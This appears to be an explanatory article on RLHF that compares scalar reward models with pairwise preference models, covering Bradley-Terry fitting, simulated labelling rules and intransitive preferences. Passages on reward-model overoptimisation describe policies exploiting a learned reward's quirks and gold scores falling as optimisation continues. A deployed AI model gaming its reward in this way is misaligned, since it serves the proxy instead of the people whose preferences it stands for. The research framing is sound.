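# Using scalar reward models as proxies for preference models in RLHF experiments

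## Reward models, preference models and why one stands in for the other

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of its outputs. It is useful when the goal is hard to write as a formula. For example, most people can pick the better of two summaries, even though few could define a good one. RLHF turns many such choices into a training signal. The method began in control problems and other traditional areas of reinforcement learning, became famous with the release of ChatGPT, and is now one of several stages in training large language models, as Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

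An RLHF experiment needs a preference oracle, a source of judgments about which of two responses is better. People are the natural choice, since RLHF aims at their preferences, but researchers often use a reward model instead. A reward model is a network that gives each response a single score, and the experimenter uses the scores of two responses to predict which one a person would choose. Whether this substitution is harmless depends on what a score can represent, and therefore on how the parts of RLHF fit together.

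### How RLHF works

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, usually because its developers have trained it on example answers. This starting model is called the reference policy, μ. In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the model being trained, treated here as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x.

The reference policy produces two or more responses to each prompt, and people then compare them. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and chose the more helpful one. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time to collect comparisons faster,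 since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The comparisons are noisy (Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time), so a model of such data has to predict probabilities.

The third step fits a model to the comparisons, and in ordinary RLHF this is a reward model. It takes in a prompt and one response and gives out one number, r(x, y). Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small layer that outputs a single value. Since the labellers supplied choices and no numbers, the fit needs an assumption that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

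P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here y ≻ y' means that y is chosen over y', and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If one response scores 2 and another scores 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives the first response a 73% chance of being chosen. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. A difference of 3 gives 95%.

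*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) takes a behavioural interpretation of the formula from discrete choice theory. In this interpretation, a person perceives each response's true score plus a random error, and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities exactly match the formula above. This interpretation assumes that the true scores lie on one underlying scale and that people disagree because they perceive those scores with error.

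Training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. For a pair in which people chose y_w and rejected y_l, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the two responses score 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller picked the higher-scoring response and 1.31 when the labeller picked the other. Training reduces the average loss over the whole dataset.

Last comes the policy itself. The developer trains a new policy π to earn high scores without moving far from the reference policy, which gives the RLHF objective:

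maximise E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ μ), with y drawn from π

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π's distribution over responses has moved from μ's, and τ sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Developers typically optimise this objective with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), but the ideal solution has a closed form:

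π*(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ)

The optimal policy reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the reward divided by τ, the coefficient on the KL penalty. At τ = 1, a one-point higher reward multiplies a response's odds against another response by about 2.7. At τ = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000. The coefficient varies a good deal in practice, and Anthropic's 2022 paper used 0.001 and said the penalty might be unnecessary.

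### Models that take two responses

A preference model takes in the prompt and both responses together and gives out the probability P(y ≻ y' | x) directly. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train theirs with the ordinary cross-entropy loss for a yes-or-no question:

−log P(y_w ≻ y_l | x)

The preference model's loss is the reward model's loss without the Bradley-Terry step. Munos and colleagues require only that the probabilities for the two orders sum to 1, so if y beats y' with probability 0.7, then y' beats y with probability 0.3. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, the model's output approaches the share of people who would choose y over y'.

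If a reward model gives responses A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0, the formula implies that A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, so A must beat C 88% of the time. A preference model can assign any probability to that last pair, even one below 50%, which would make the preferences cyclic.

The literature does not use the two names consistently. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early paper on preference training, a "preference model" has a head that "predicts a single scalar 'score'" for one text. Anthropic's 2022 paper uses "preference model", or PM, for the same kind of network and calculates the probability that A beats B from the difference between their PM scores. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) has "preference reward models", also of the Bradley-Terry form. The November 2026 version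 of Lambert's book still lists the Bradley-Terry reward model with "Preference Model" in brackets after it. All of these are reward models in the sense used here, where a preference model is always pairwise. When reading an older paper, it helps to check whether the network takes one response at a time or two.

### What each kind of model is for

A reward model gives the policy something to maximise. A preference model gives only the chance of beating a particular rival, so a training method that uses one has to settle who the rival is. Write P(π ≻ π') for the probability that a response drawn from π beats one drawn from π'. Munos and colleagues make the rival a second player, who is also free to choose a policy, and set up a game in which the first player tries to raise, and the second to lower, the quantity

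P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π ‖ μ) + τ KL(π' ‖ μ)

The game penalizes each player for straying from the reference policy. Munos and colleagues prove that it has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Because the game is symmetric, both players end up with the same policy. Without the penalty (τ = 0), an equilibrium policy, called a Nash policy, is one that no other policy beats more than half the time. The objective uses preferences rather than a score.

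Two other methods often appear in these comparisons, and both skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. One is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, which rearranges the closed-form solution above to express the reward of a response as τ log(π(y | x) / μ(y | x)) plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, leaving a loss on the policy alone that a developer can minimise directly on the recorded comparisons. DPO therefore still assumes Bradley-Terry, and in theory it reaches the same policy as RLHF with a fitted reward model.

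Identity preference optimisation (IPO) drops that assumption. It keeps the form of the RLHF objective but, as *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, replaces the reward with the response's average win rate against responses from the reference policy. Its loss on a labelled pair is a squared error that pulls the log of the ratio π(y_w | x) μ(y_l | x) / (π(y_l | x) μ(y_w | x)) towards 1/(2τ). Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, emphasise that the square has a regularising effect. When every label for a pair favours the same response, DPO's loss keeps falling as the ratio grows without limit, while IPO's reaches its minimum at a finite ratio. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) attributes this difference to DPO's implicit reward, which has no upper bound and can outweigh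 the KL penalty, whereas a win rate cannot exceed 1.

### Why researchers replace people with a score

The most obvious reason for the substitution is cost. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, paid crowdworkers a median of $21 an hour. Preference labels for their 10,000 training instructions cost $3,000, and evaluating each model on 805 test instructions cost another $242. The labels are a one-time expense, but evaluation costs grow with every new model, and a study of training methods produces many models.

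Some questions also need far more labels than others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies how far a policy can optimise against an imperfect reward model before the true quality of its responses declines. This required estimating small effects at many points along many training runs. The paper used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers to label 100,000 comparisons. At the rate in *AlpacaFarm*, about $300 per thousand, human labels would have cost some $30,000, not counting any evaluation of the trained policies. The gold model also scored the policies' responses throughout training, and these scores rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued. With human labellers, each point on these curves would need its own round of labelling.

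To describe n responses completely, a reward model needs n scores, while a pairwise oracle needs n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. Dubois and colleagues ran best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, with n = 1,024. That takes 1,024 scores, whereas comparing every pair of the same responses would take 523,776 comparisons. A knockout tournament would need only 1,023, but it reliably finds the best response only if preferences are consistent enough that the same response wins whatever the draw, which is part of what a single scale assumes.

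Reward models are also easy to obtain. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) uses the open-source reward model from *AlpacaFarm* both to label the training pairs and to judge the finished policies. In one experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024) uses a publicly available classifier of film reviews as its gold model, although the classifier was not built to model preferences. The score is the log-probability that a review is positive minus the log-probability that it is negative. For a second experiment, on summarisation, the researchers fitted a gold model to human comparisons and reported a validation accuracy of 0.736, which they called a strong correlation with human judgement. That may be fair, given how often people disagree with each other, but the model's preference still differs from the human choice in about a quarter of the held-out comparisons.

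The main alternative to a reward model as a cheap oracle is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to pick the better of two responses. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) describes these as the two main approaches for researchers who need a proxy for human preference. The judges that Dubois and colleagues used for evaluation cost $12 per thousand comparisons and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth human. An LLM judge sees both responses, so its preferences don't have to fit a single scale, but it has to be run on each pair.

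### Two uses of the same kind of model

An RLHF experiment can use a reward model to label comparisons or to train the policy, and Gao and colleagues' set-up does both. In ordinary RLHF, people label comparisons, a reward model learns from the labels, and the policy trains against that reward model. In the synthetic version, a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters replaces the human labellers. A second reward model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learns from the gold model's labels, and the policy trains against this second model.

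The learned model is a component of the method under study. It may mispredict people's preferences, but a researcher can measure the error by asking people. The gold model replaces the people. Within the experiment its scores are correct by definition, and anything in human preferences that a score cannot express is absent. "Scalar proxy" here means a reward model used as this oracle, and this use raises the questions about cycles, targets and rankings of methods. Gao and colleagues use the terms differently, calling the learned model the "proxy" and the scalar proxy the "gold" model.

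Theoretical work makes the same substitution. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) introduces the preference oracle as "a human evaluator", then in the next sentence uses the Bradley-Terry model as the oracle, "following prior works". *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry as the common model of human comparison data, so the convention is still in use.

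*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defends the gold-model design by arguing that fitting a small reward model to a powerful gold one simulates what developers do when they fit a large reward model to the very large "human RM". The analogy works well for studying errors that come from limited size or limited data, but it assumes that people have a reward function of the same form, only bigger. If they don't, a gold model differs from them in kind and not just in detail, and collecting more of its labels will not reveal the difference.

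## Turning a scalar score into simulated preferences

An experimenter using a scalar proxy has to choose a rule for turning two scores into a preference. Papers often describe this rule only briefly, although it determines how noisy the simulated annotators are and can change which of two policies wins.

### Where the score enters an experiment

A scalar proxy can label pairs of responses before training. The researcher samples two responses to each prompt, scores both, and records one as chosen and the other as rejected. DPO or IPO can then train on these pairs as they would on human choices.

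In online training, the policy keeps producing new responses, and the proxy supplies preferences between them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that when they gathered comparisons only at the beginning of training, the learned reward captured only part of the task. On the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies. An online oracle has to be available for the whole run, so replacing people with a score is more tempting here than for a fixed dataset.

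After training, the researcher can use the proxy to compare the finished policies, either by their average scores or by win rates computed from those scores. The two methods can rank the policies differently. Suppose policy A produces responses that score 0, 0 and 10 equally often, while policy B's responses always score 1. A has the higher average, 3.3 against 1. If the higher score wins each comparison, B wins two thirds of the time. If B instead wins each comparison with probability σ(r_B − r_A), its win rate is 49%, slightly below A's.

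Gao and colleagues used their gold model both to label and to judge, but different models can do the two jobs. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) took training preferences from reward models and used an LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, for the main evaluation. If a researcher wants to know how much people would like the policies, a separate judge is safer, because a policy that has learned the labelling model's quirks will also score well when that model is the judge.

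### Conversion rules

Under the simplest rule, the response with the higher score always wins. It gets a hard label of 1, and the loser gets 0. Only the order of the scores matters, so a lead of 0.01 produces the same label as a lead of 10. Doubling every score, or applying any other transformation that preserves their order, also leaves the labels unchanged.

Sampling each label at random preserves some information about the size of the gap between two scores. If y and y' have scores r and r', y is preferred with probability σ(r − r'), so the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Repeated labels for a pair are mixed when the scores are close and become nearly unanimous as the gap grows. A learner with enough data can therefore recover the gaps between scores as well as their order.

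The experimenter can also use the win probability directly, as a soft label or as a payoff in a game, instead of sampling a label. Cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, so soft labels give the same average gradient as sampled ones, without the sampling noise. When the win probability is 0.731, a single sampled label has a standard deviation of 0.44.

Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD for their preference game. At each step, the current policy generates one response, and a geometric mixture of the current and initial policies generates the other. The payoff is the preference model's probability that the first response beats the second. Replacing that probability with σ(r − r') takes one line of code and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Human annotators could not supply the same information with the same number of queries, because each gives one choice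 per question and estimating a probability takes many choices.

Online methods often generate more than two responses per prompt. The researcher scores K of them and keeps the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring as the chosen and rejected responses. These pairs have unusually large score gaps, so a small error in the scores will rarely reverse the label. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, two random responses differ by 1.13 on average, the best and worst of five by 2.33, and the best and worst of eight by 2.85.

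The drawback is that some proofs require pairs that are typical of the policy, and best-and-worst pairs are not. Wu and colleagues, for example, show that their practical training loss is equivalent to the loss in their theory. The proof assumes that both responses come directly from the current policy and that a random draw decides the label. A best-and-worst pair with a hard label meets neither condition, so the proof does not cover it, though the method may still work well.

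These rules all start from a single reward scale, but an experimenter who wants richer preferences without collecting human data can combine several reward models. Averaging the models' preference probabilities usually produces preferences that are no longer Bradley-Terry, while averaging their scores keeps the preferences Bradley-Terry because the result is just another score.

Averaging the preference probabilities of several reward models can produce a mixture that no single set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces. For example, suppose two reward models have equal weight. The first scores A four points above B and gives B and C the same score. The second gives A and B the same score and scores B four points above C. The averaged probability that A beats B is (0.982 + 0.5)/2 = 0.741, and B beats C with the same probability. Under Bradley-Terry, those two probabilities imply that A beats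 C 89% of the time, but the mixture gives 98% because both models score A four points above C. A majority vote among three or more reward models can also produce preferences that no single set of scores fits, and both votes and mixtures can produce cycles.

### The scale of the scores

If two responses have scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the hard label is 1 for the first, and the Bradley-Terry probability that it is preferred is σ(1) = 0.731. Dividing every score by ten keeps the ranking and the hard label the same but lowers the probability to σ(0.1) = 0.525.

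| Scores | Hard label | σ(r − r') |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 | 1 | 0.99995 |
| 2.0 and 1.0 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.525 |

With random labels, the change of units greatly affects how much data an experiment needs. At a probability of 0.731, about 15 labels are enough to put the first response ahead by two standard errors. At 0.525, it takes about 1,600. If the probability is used as the payoff, the first response's lead over an even chance shrinks from 0.231 to 0.025, so a fixed KL penalty counts about nine times as much relative to that lead. Large scores have the opposite effect and make random labels almost deterministic, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes for its own synthetic preferences.

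Whether a reward model's scores have a right scale depends on how developers trained it. If they fit it to human choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, those choices determine the scale, because score gaps that are too wide or too narrow increase the loss.

A scorer trained by regression on ratings has no such anchor. Its loss is the squared difference between its output and the rating a person gave, so the output estimates a rating. If one response averages 8 out of 10 and another averages 6, the first has a σ(2), or 88%, chance of being preferred. Converting the same ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 before training would change this to σ(0.2), or 55%, even though the raters' opinions are the same.

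Average ratings also leave out how much people differ. If two responses average 8 and 6, nearly everyone might prefer the first, or a third of people might prefer the second. The correct preference probability differs between these cases, so no formula can recover it from the two averages alone.

Even the Bradley-Terry loss does not fix the scale of the scores when the training labels are hard. If the scores already rank every training pair correctly, multiplying them all by any factor greater than one lowers the loss further. The final scale then depends on when training stops and how strongly the developer regularises the model.

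One remedy is to add a temperature, T, and use σ((r − r')/T). Fitting T to a modest set of human comparisons makes the noise realistic on average, but a single T cannot capture topics on which people disagree more than usual. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) include this parameter in their theory in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their guarantee for noisy labels depends on the temperature relative to the spread of the true rewards, so stretching the scores has the same effect as lowering the temperature. In their experiments, however, they use σ(r − r') with the raw scores, so the noise level depends on whatever scale the reward model happens to have.

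Hard labels avoid the problem entirely, but at the price of simulated annotators who, unlike real ones, never disagree.

### Labels from a known task reward

Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games, for which programmers had already written reward functions. The agents did not receive these rewards but learned from comparisons between one- to two-second clips of their own behaviour. In the human runs, contractors made most of the comparisons. In the synthetic runs, a program added up the task reward in each clip and picked the clip with the larger total.

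The synthetic labels were therefore hard, with no random draw. When two clips had equal totals, which was fairly common in games where points are rare, the program recorded indifference by giving each clip half a vote. Only the learner used the Bradley-Terry formula, which linked the choices to predicted rewards summed over each clip. To allow for human error, the learner's model also included a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which capped its predicted probabilities at 95%, although the synthetic oracle made no errors.

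Christiano and colleagues ran both kinds of oracle on the same tasks, which directly tests substituting synthetic labels for human ones. On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as synthetic runs that used 40% fewer labels. The researchers suggest several possible reasons for the gap, including mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling.

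Human labels did better than the score on two tasks, which should not happen if people are simply a noisier version of it. The contractors for Ant, a four-legged robot, were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this worked better than the bonus for standing upright in the programmed reward. In the driving game Enduro, labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, so agents got useful feedback before they could actually pass one. In both cases the labellers applied a different and more helpful standard than the score, and adding random errors to the synthetic labels would not have reproduced that advantage. The evidence is thin, though, because each human result comes from a single run, while the synthetic results average three or five.

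Christiano and colleagues also tried training the reward model by regression on the true total reward of each clip. On the robotics tasks this worked much worse than learning from comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. Converting scores to preferences can thus help even when the scores are exact.

### The gold reward model

Gao and colleagues applied the same design to language models, with a learned reward model in place of the programmed one. They too used hard labels, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. A footnote mentions that they also tried sampling the labels instead, which gave noisier results.

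Hard labels don't record how confident the gold model is, so reward models trained on them are miscalibrated. After the experiments, Gao and colleagues rescaled these models to match soft labels on a validation set. They also shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. These changes don't affect best-of-n sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores.

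Their main result describes how the average gold score, R, changes as the policy moves away from where it started. They measure the distance as d = √KL(π ‖ μ) and find different curves for the two ways of optimising against the learned model:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α determines the early gains and β the later losses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), after which the gold score falls even as the learned model's score keeps rising. Larger learned models have a smaller β, so a policy can optimise against them for longer before the gold score declines. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

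With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, learned models of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score that a policy could reach at a given distance. It acted much like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

The paper also notes that the experiment measures the gap between the learned model and the labels, but a gold model cannot show how people's labels can differ from what they want. The results might also fail to transfer because reward models resemble one another. Here, the gold and learned models all had the GPT-3 architecture, so they may have shared blind spots that a person would not have.

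Later work has found the same rise and fall in other settings. In a review of this work, Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that direct methods such as DPO overoptimise in a similar way, and studies in which ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it.

Their own experiment repeats the gold-model design at a larger scale and tests how the damage depends on the number of comparisons, M. The gold model has 70 billion parameters, while the learned models come from a different model family and have between 0.6 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts, the researchers sampled 600 responses and paired them off, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. They predict that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the KL budget, whichever is smaller. Raising the KL budget beyond roughly log M therefore brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.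 More data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log M by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues ran the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models with both hard labels and labels drawn from σ(r − r'). The two sets differed on 33.6% of labels, the rate one would expect if every pair were about 0.7 points apart. The predicted curve still fitted well. For the smallest learned model with best-of-n, it explained 99% of the variation in peak gold score with hard labels and 95% with random ones, although a plain log M curve did about equally well there. The overall pattern therefore does not seem to depend on which rule is used. However, both rules rely on a single score, and Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

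### Which oracles general-preference methods use

Gao and colleagues study reward models, so a scalar oracle suits their question. It is a more surprising choice in work on general preferences, whose stated purpose is to handle preferences that no score can represent.

Wu and colleagues motivate their method with evidence that human preferences are often not transitive, and extend the two-player preference game to many players. In the main version, TD-MNPO, a policy competes against a mixture of its own earlier versions. The training preferences come from one reward model, ArmoRM, which they chose to avoid the cost of human annotation. Preferences derived from a single score, whether as hard labels or Bradley-Terry probabilities, cannot form a cycle, so the training data for TD-MNPO contained none of the non-transitive preferences that motivated the method.

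A second version, HT-MNPO, uses three reward models to simulate people with different standards. Each player has its own reward model, so the method never combines the models' preferences by voting or pooling probabilities. The players can disagree, but each player's preferences still follow a single scale. The theoretical guarantee of reaching an equilibrium doesn't hold for this version because it requires all players to share one oracle.

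Software can encourage the same substitution. TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models, includes an implementation of Nash-MD that Daniele Calandriello, one of the algorithm's original authors, helped contribute. In version 0.11.1, the example in its documentation, Hugging Face's *Nash-MD Trainer*, used a scalar reward model, and the trainer had no argument for a pairwise judge. A later release, described in the notes *Major and breaking changes*, let users supply a judge instead and added an option for PairRM, a trained model that compares two responses, to return a probability with an adjustable temperature.

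By September 2025, Hugging Face had made PairRM the default example and offered a reward model as an alternative. In its March post *TRL v1.0* (2026), Hugging Face wrote that the library's general interface for judges "was never really used" and survived mostly as legacy code. As of August 2026, the documentation again lists only a reward model as the source of preferences for Nash-MD. The trainer logs the probability, "according to the reward model", that the policy's response beats the mixture's. The documentation does not give the formula, but σ(r − r') is the obvious candidate.

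| Work | Stage | Oracle | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues, 2024 | Training | Preference model learned from pairwise human feedback | Trained pairwise model |
| Hugging Face, TRL 0.11.1 | Training | Reward model | Scalar model |
| Hugging Face, September 2025 | Training | PairRM in the example; reward model optional | Trained pairwise model or scalar model |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025, TD-MNPO | Training | ArmoRM | Scalar model |
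| Wu and colleagues, 2025, HT-MNPO | Training | ArmoRM, Skywork-Reward-V2 and Athene-RM, one per player | Scalar models |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025, both versions | Main evaluation | GPT-5-mini | LLM judge |
| Hugging Face, August 2026 | Training | Reward model | Scalar model |

Readers therefore can't reliably infer from a method's name what kind of preferences it was trained on. For instance, the current TRL example for Nash-MD gives the algorithm one number per response, although Nash-MD was designed for arbitrary pairwise preferences.

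## What a fitted score keeps and what it loses

Fitting a reward model turns a table of pairwise preferences into a list of scores. For n responses to a prompt, the table has n(n − 1)/2 free entries, one probability for each pair. The list has n scores but only n − 1 free numbers, because only score differences affect the predictions. Zeng and colleagues note the same ambiguity in estimation, where the comparisons determine a unique reward function only after the analyst sets the score of one reference response.

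With two responses, there is one preference probability to match and one score difference to match it with, so a reward model can fit any probability except 0 or 1. Three responses have three pairwise probabilities but only two independent score differences. Ten responses have 45 probabilities and 9 independent differences, and a hundred have 4,950 and 99. A reward model can therefore get every pair in a large set right only if most of the probabilities follow from the others.

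### The triangle test

The condition is simplest in log-odds:

L(A, B) = log [P(A ≻ B) / P(B ≻ A)]

An even chance has log-odds of 0, a 73% chance has log-odds of 1, and a 27% chance has −1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, L(A, B) is the score difference r(A) − r(B). Adding the log-odds around a triangle of three responses makes every score cancel:

L(A, B) + L(B, C) + L(C, A) = 0

Conversely, suppose the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle. Give one response, C, a score of 0 and every other response y a score of r(y) = L(y, C). For any A and B, the triangle condition then gives L(A, B) = L(A, C) − L(B, C) = r(A) − r(B), so these scores reproduce the whole table. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves the same equivalence for Elo ratings, the chess ratings that use the Bradley-Terry formula in different units.

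Checking the triangles that contain one fixed response is enough. There are (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 of these, which equals the number of probabilities minus the number of score differences.

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) compares the condition to currency trading. A single list of currency prices can explain all the exchange rates exactly when no trader can profit by trading around any triangle of currencies, such as from dollars to euros to yen and back to dollars. The logarithm of an exchange rate corresponds to the log-odds, and the logarithm of a price to the score.

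The test has two practical limits. When everyone prefers A to B, the log-odds are infinite and no finite scores fit. The test also needs data on every pair. Jiang and colleagues give an example with missing pairs where every available triangle is consistent, but the preferences around a loop of six items are not.

### The additive part and the cyclic remainder

A table that fails the test may fail slightly or completely. Jiang and colleagues measure the failure by splitting the log-odds into a part that scores can express and a part that they cannot. When data exist for every pair and all pairs count equally, the score of response i is its average log-odds against all n responses, counting 0 against itself:

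r(i) = (1/n) Σ_j L(i, j)

The remainder, C(i, j), is whatever the score differences leave unexplained:

L(i, j) = [r(i) − r(j)] + C(i, j)

Substituting the scores into this equation shows that C(i, j) is the average of the triangle sums L(i, j) + L(j, k) + L(k, i) over every response k. C is zero for every pair exactly when the table passes the triangle test.

For each response, the remainders against all rivals sum to zero. If they make the response stronger against some rivals than its score implies, they make it weaker against others by the same total. The score is an average over rivals, so the remainders cancel out of it completely.

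The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add to the sum of squares of the original log-odds. The remainder's share of that total is a natural measure of how badly scores fit, from 0 when preferences are additive to 1 when scores explain nothing. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking.

They also separate inconsistency within triangles from inconsistency that appears only around longer loops. If most of it lies within triangles, they suggest, a ranking may be reliable at a coarse scale but not at a fine one. In their example, a group of gourmets cannot agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them prefer the second group to the first. Similarly, a reward model could separate good responses from bad ones while its ordering of several good ones means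 little.

A language model can produce a practically endless set of responses, so the average needs a distribution over them. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, extend the split to this setting by replacing the sum with an integral. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies it to language model alignment, with a uniform distribution over response embeddings, and proves that the split is unique. If two sets of scores both left a valid remainder, the difference between them would have to average to zero against every response, which is possible only if the two sets differ by a constant. The split is unique only for a given distribution, because weighting the responses differently changes the averages and therefore the scores.

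These papers call the additive part "transitive" and the remainder "cyclic". The names can mislead because preferences can have a cyclic remainder without containing a cycle.

### A cycle and a ranking that both fail the test

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Each of the three log-odds is log 2, or 0.693, so the triangle sum is 2.08. Each response beats one rival and loses to the other by the same margin, so its average log-odds is zero. The additive part is therefore zero, and the remainder accounts for the entire table.

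The Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of each comparison also gives the three responses equal scores, because relabelling A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the table unchanged. The fitted model therefore predicts 1/2 for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693 per comparison, the same as for random guessing, while a preference model with the true probabilities would have a loss of 0.637. This gap is small even though the reward model has learned nothing about which response wins.

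Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.6. The ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair, so there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) uses a family of games that includes this one to show that a game can be transitive without being additive. The log-odds for A over B and for B over C are each 0.405, and adding them gives 0.811, or a 69% chance that A beats C. The true figure is 60%, so the triangle sum is 0.405 and no scores fit exactly.

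| Pair | True probability | Log-odds | Additive part | Remainder | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.405 | 0.270 | 0.135 | 0.57 |
| B over C | 0.60 | 0.405 | 0.270 | 0.135 | 0.57 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.405 | 0.541 | −0.135 | 0.63 |

The remainder makes up one ninth of the sum of squares. The fit underestimates A's lead over B and B's lead over C, and overestimates A's lead over C. It preserves the order, so an experiment that uses only the sign of each preference would lose nothing here, but one that uses the probabilities would be slightly wrong on every pair.

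This pattern can arise from ordinary disagreement. If 60% of people rank the responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them in reverse, every pair splits 60 to 40. Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreement increases as two responses move further apart on the scale, but in a population with two opposed camps, the split stays the same at any distance.

### The fit preserves average win rates

The best-fitting scores make errors on individual pairs, but these errors follow a rule that Munos and colleagues derive for unlimited comparisons between responses drawn independently from a distribution π.

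For a pair z and y, write d for the score difference r(z) − r(y). The pair's expected log-likelihood is

P(z ≻ y) log σ(d) + P(y ≻ z) log σ(−d)

Its derivative with respect to d is P(z ≻ y) − σ(d), the true probability minus the predicted one. Changing r(z) shifts the difference between z and every other response at once. At the best fit the log-likelihood is flat in r(z), so the errors, weighted by how often each rival appears, must cancel:

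Σ_y π(y) P(z ≻ y) = Σ_y π(y) σ(r(z) − r(y))

The left side is the true average win rate of z against responses drawn from π, and the right side is the rate the scores predict. The fit therefore gets every response's average win rate right, even when it gets individual pairs wrong. In the 60% example, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and C, and the fitted probabilities of 0.57 and 0.63 also average 0.60.

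The rule also explains the counts at the start. There are n average win rates, but their average under π is always 1/2, so only n − 1 are free. Matching these uses up all n − 1 score differences and leaves no freedom to match anything else. Tables with the same average win rates therefore get the same scores, however much their individual entries differ.

A fitted score can have large errors on individual pairs. In a 2018 paper, Balduzzi and colleagues fit Elo ratings to results among eight Go programs, seven of them variants of AlphaGo. Three of the programs form a cycle. A variant with a value network beats a variant with a policy network 70% of the time, the policy-network variant always beats a program called Zen, and Zen beats the value-network variant 60% of the time. Under the fitted ratings, the wrong program is the favourite in two of these three match-ups. The policy-network variant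 has a predicted 59% chance of beating the value-network variant but wins 30% of the time, and the value-network variant has a predicted 58% chance of beating Zen but wins 40% of the time.

### The scores depend on which responses people compare

The average win rate in the fitting condition is taken over π, the distribution that produced the responses. If the preferences are additive, the choice of π doesn't matter, because the true scores satisfy the condition for every π. Munos and colleagues prove that otherwise the fitted scores depend on π, even with unlimited data.

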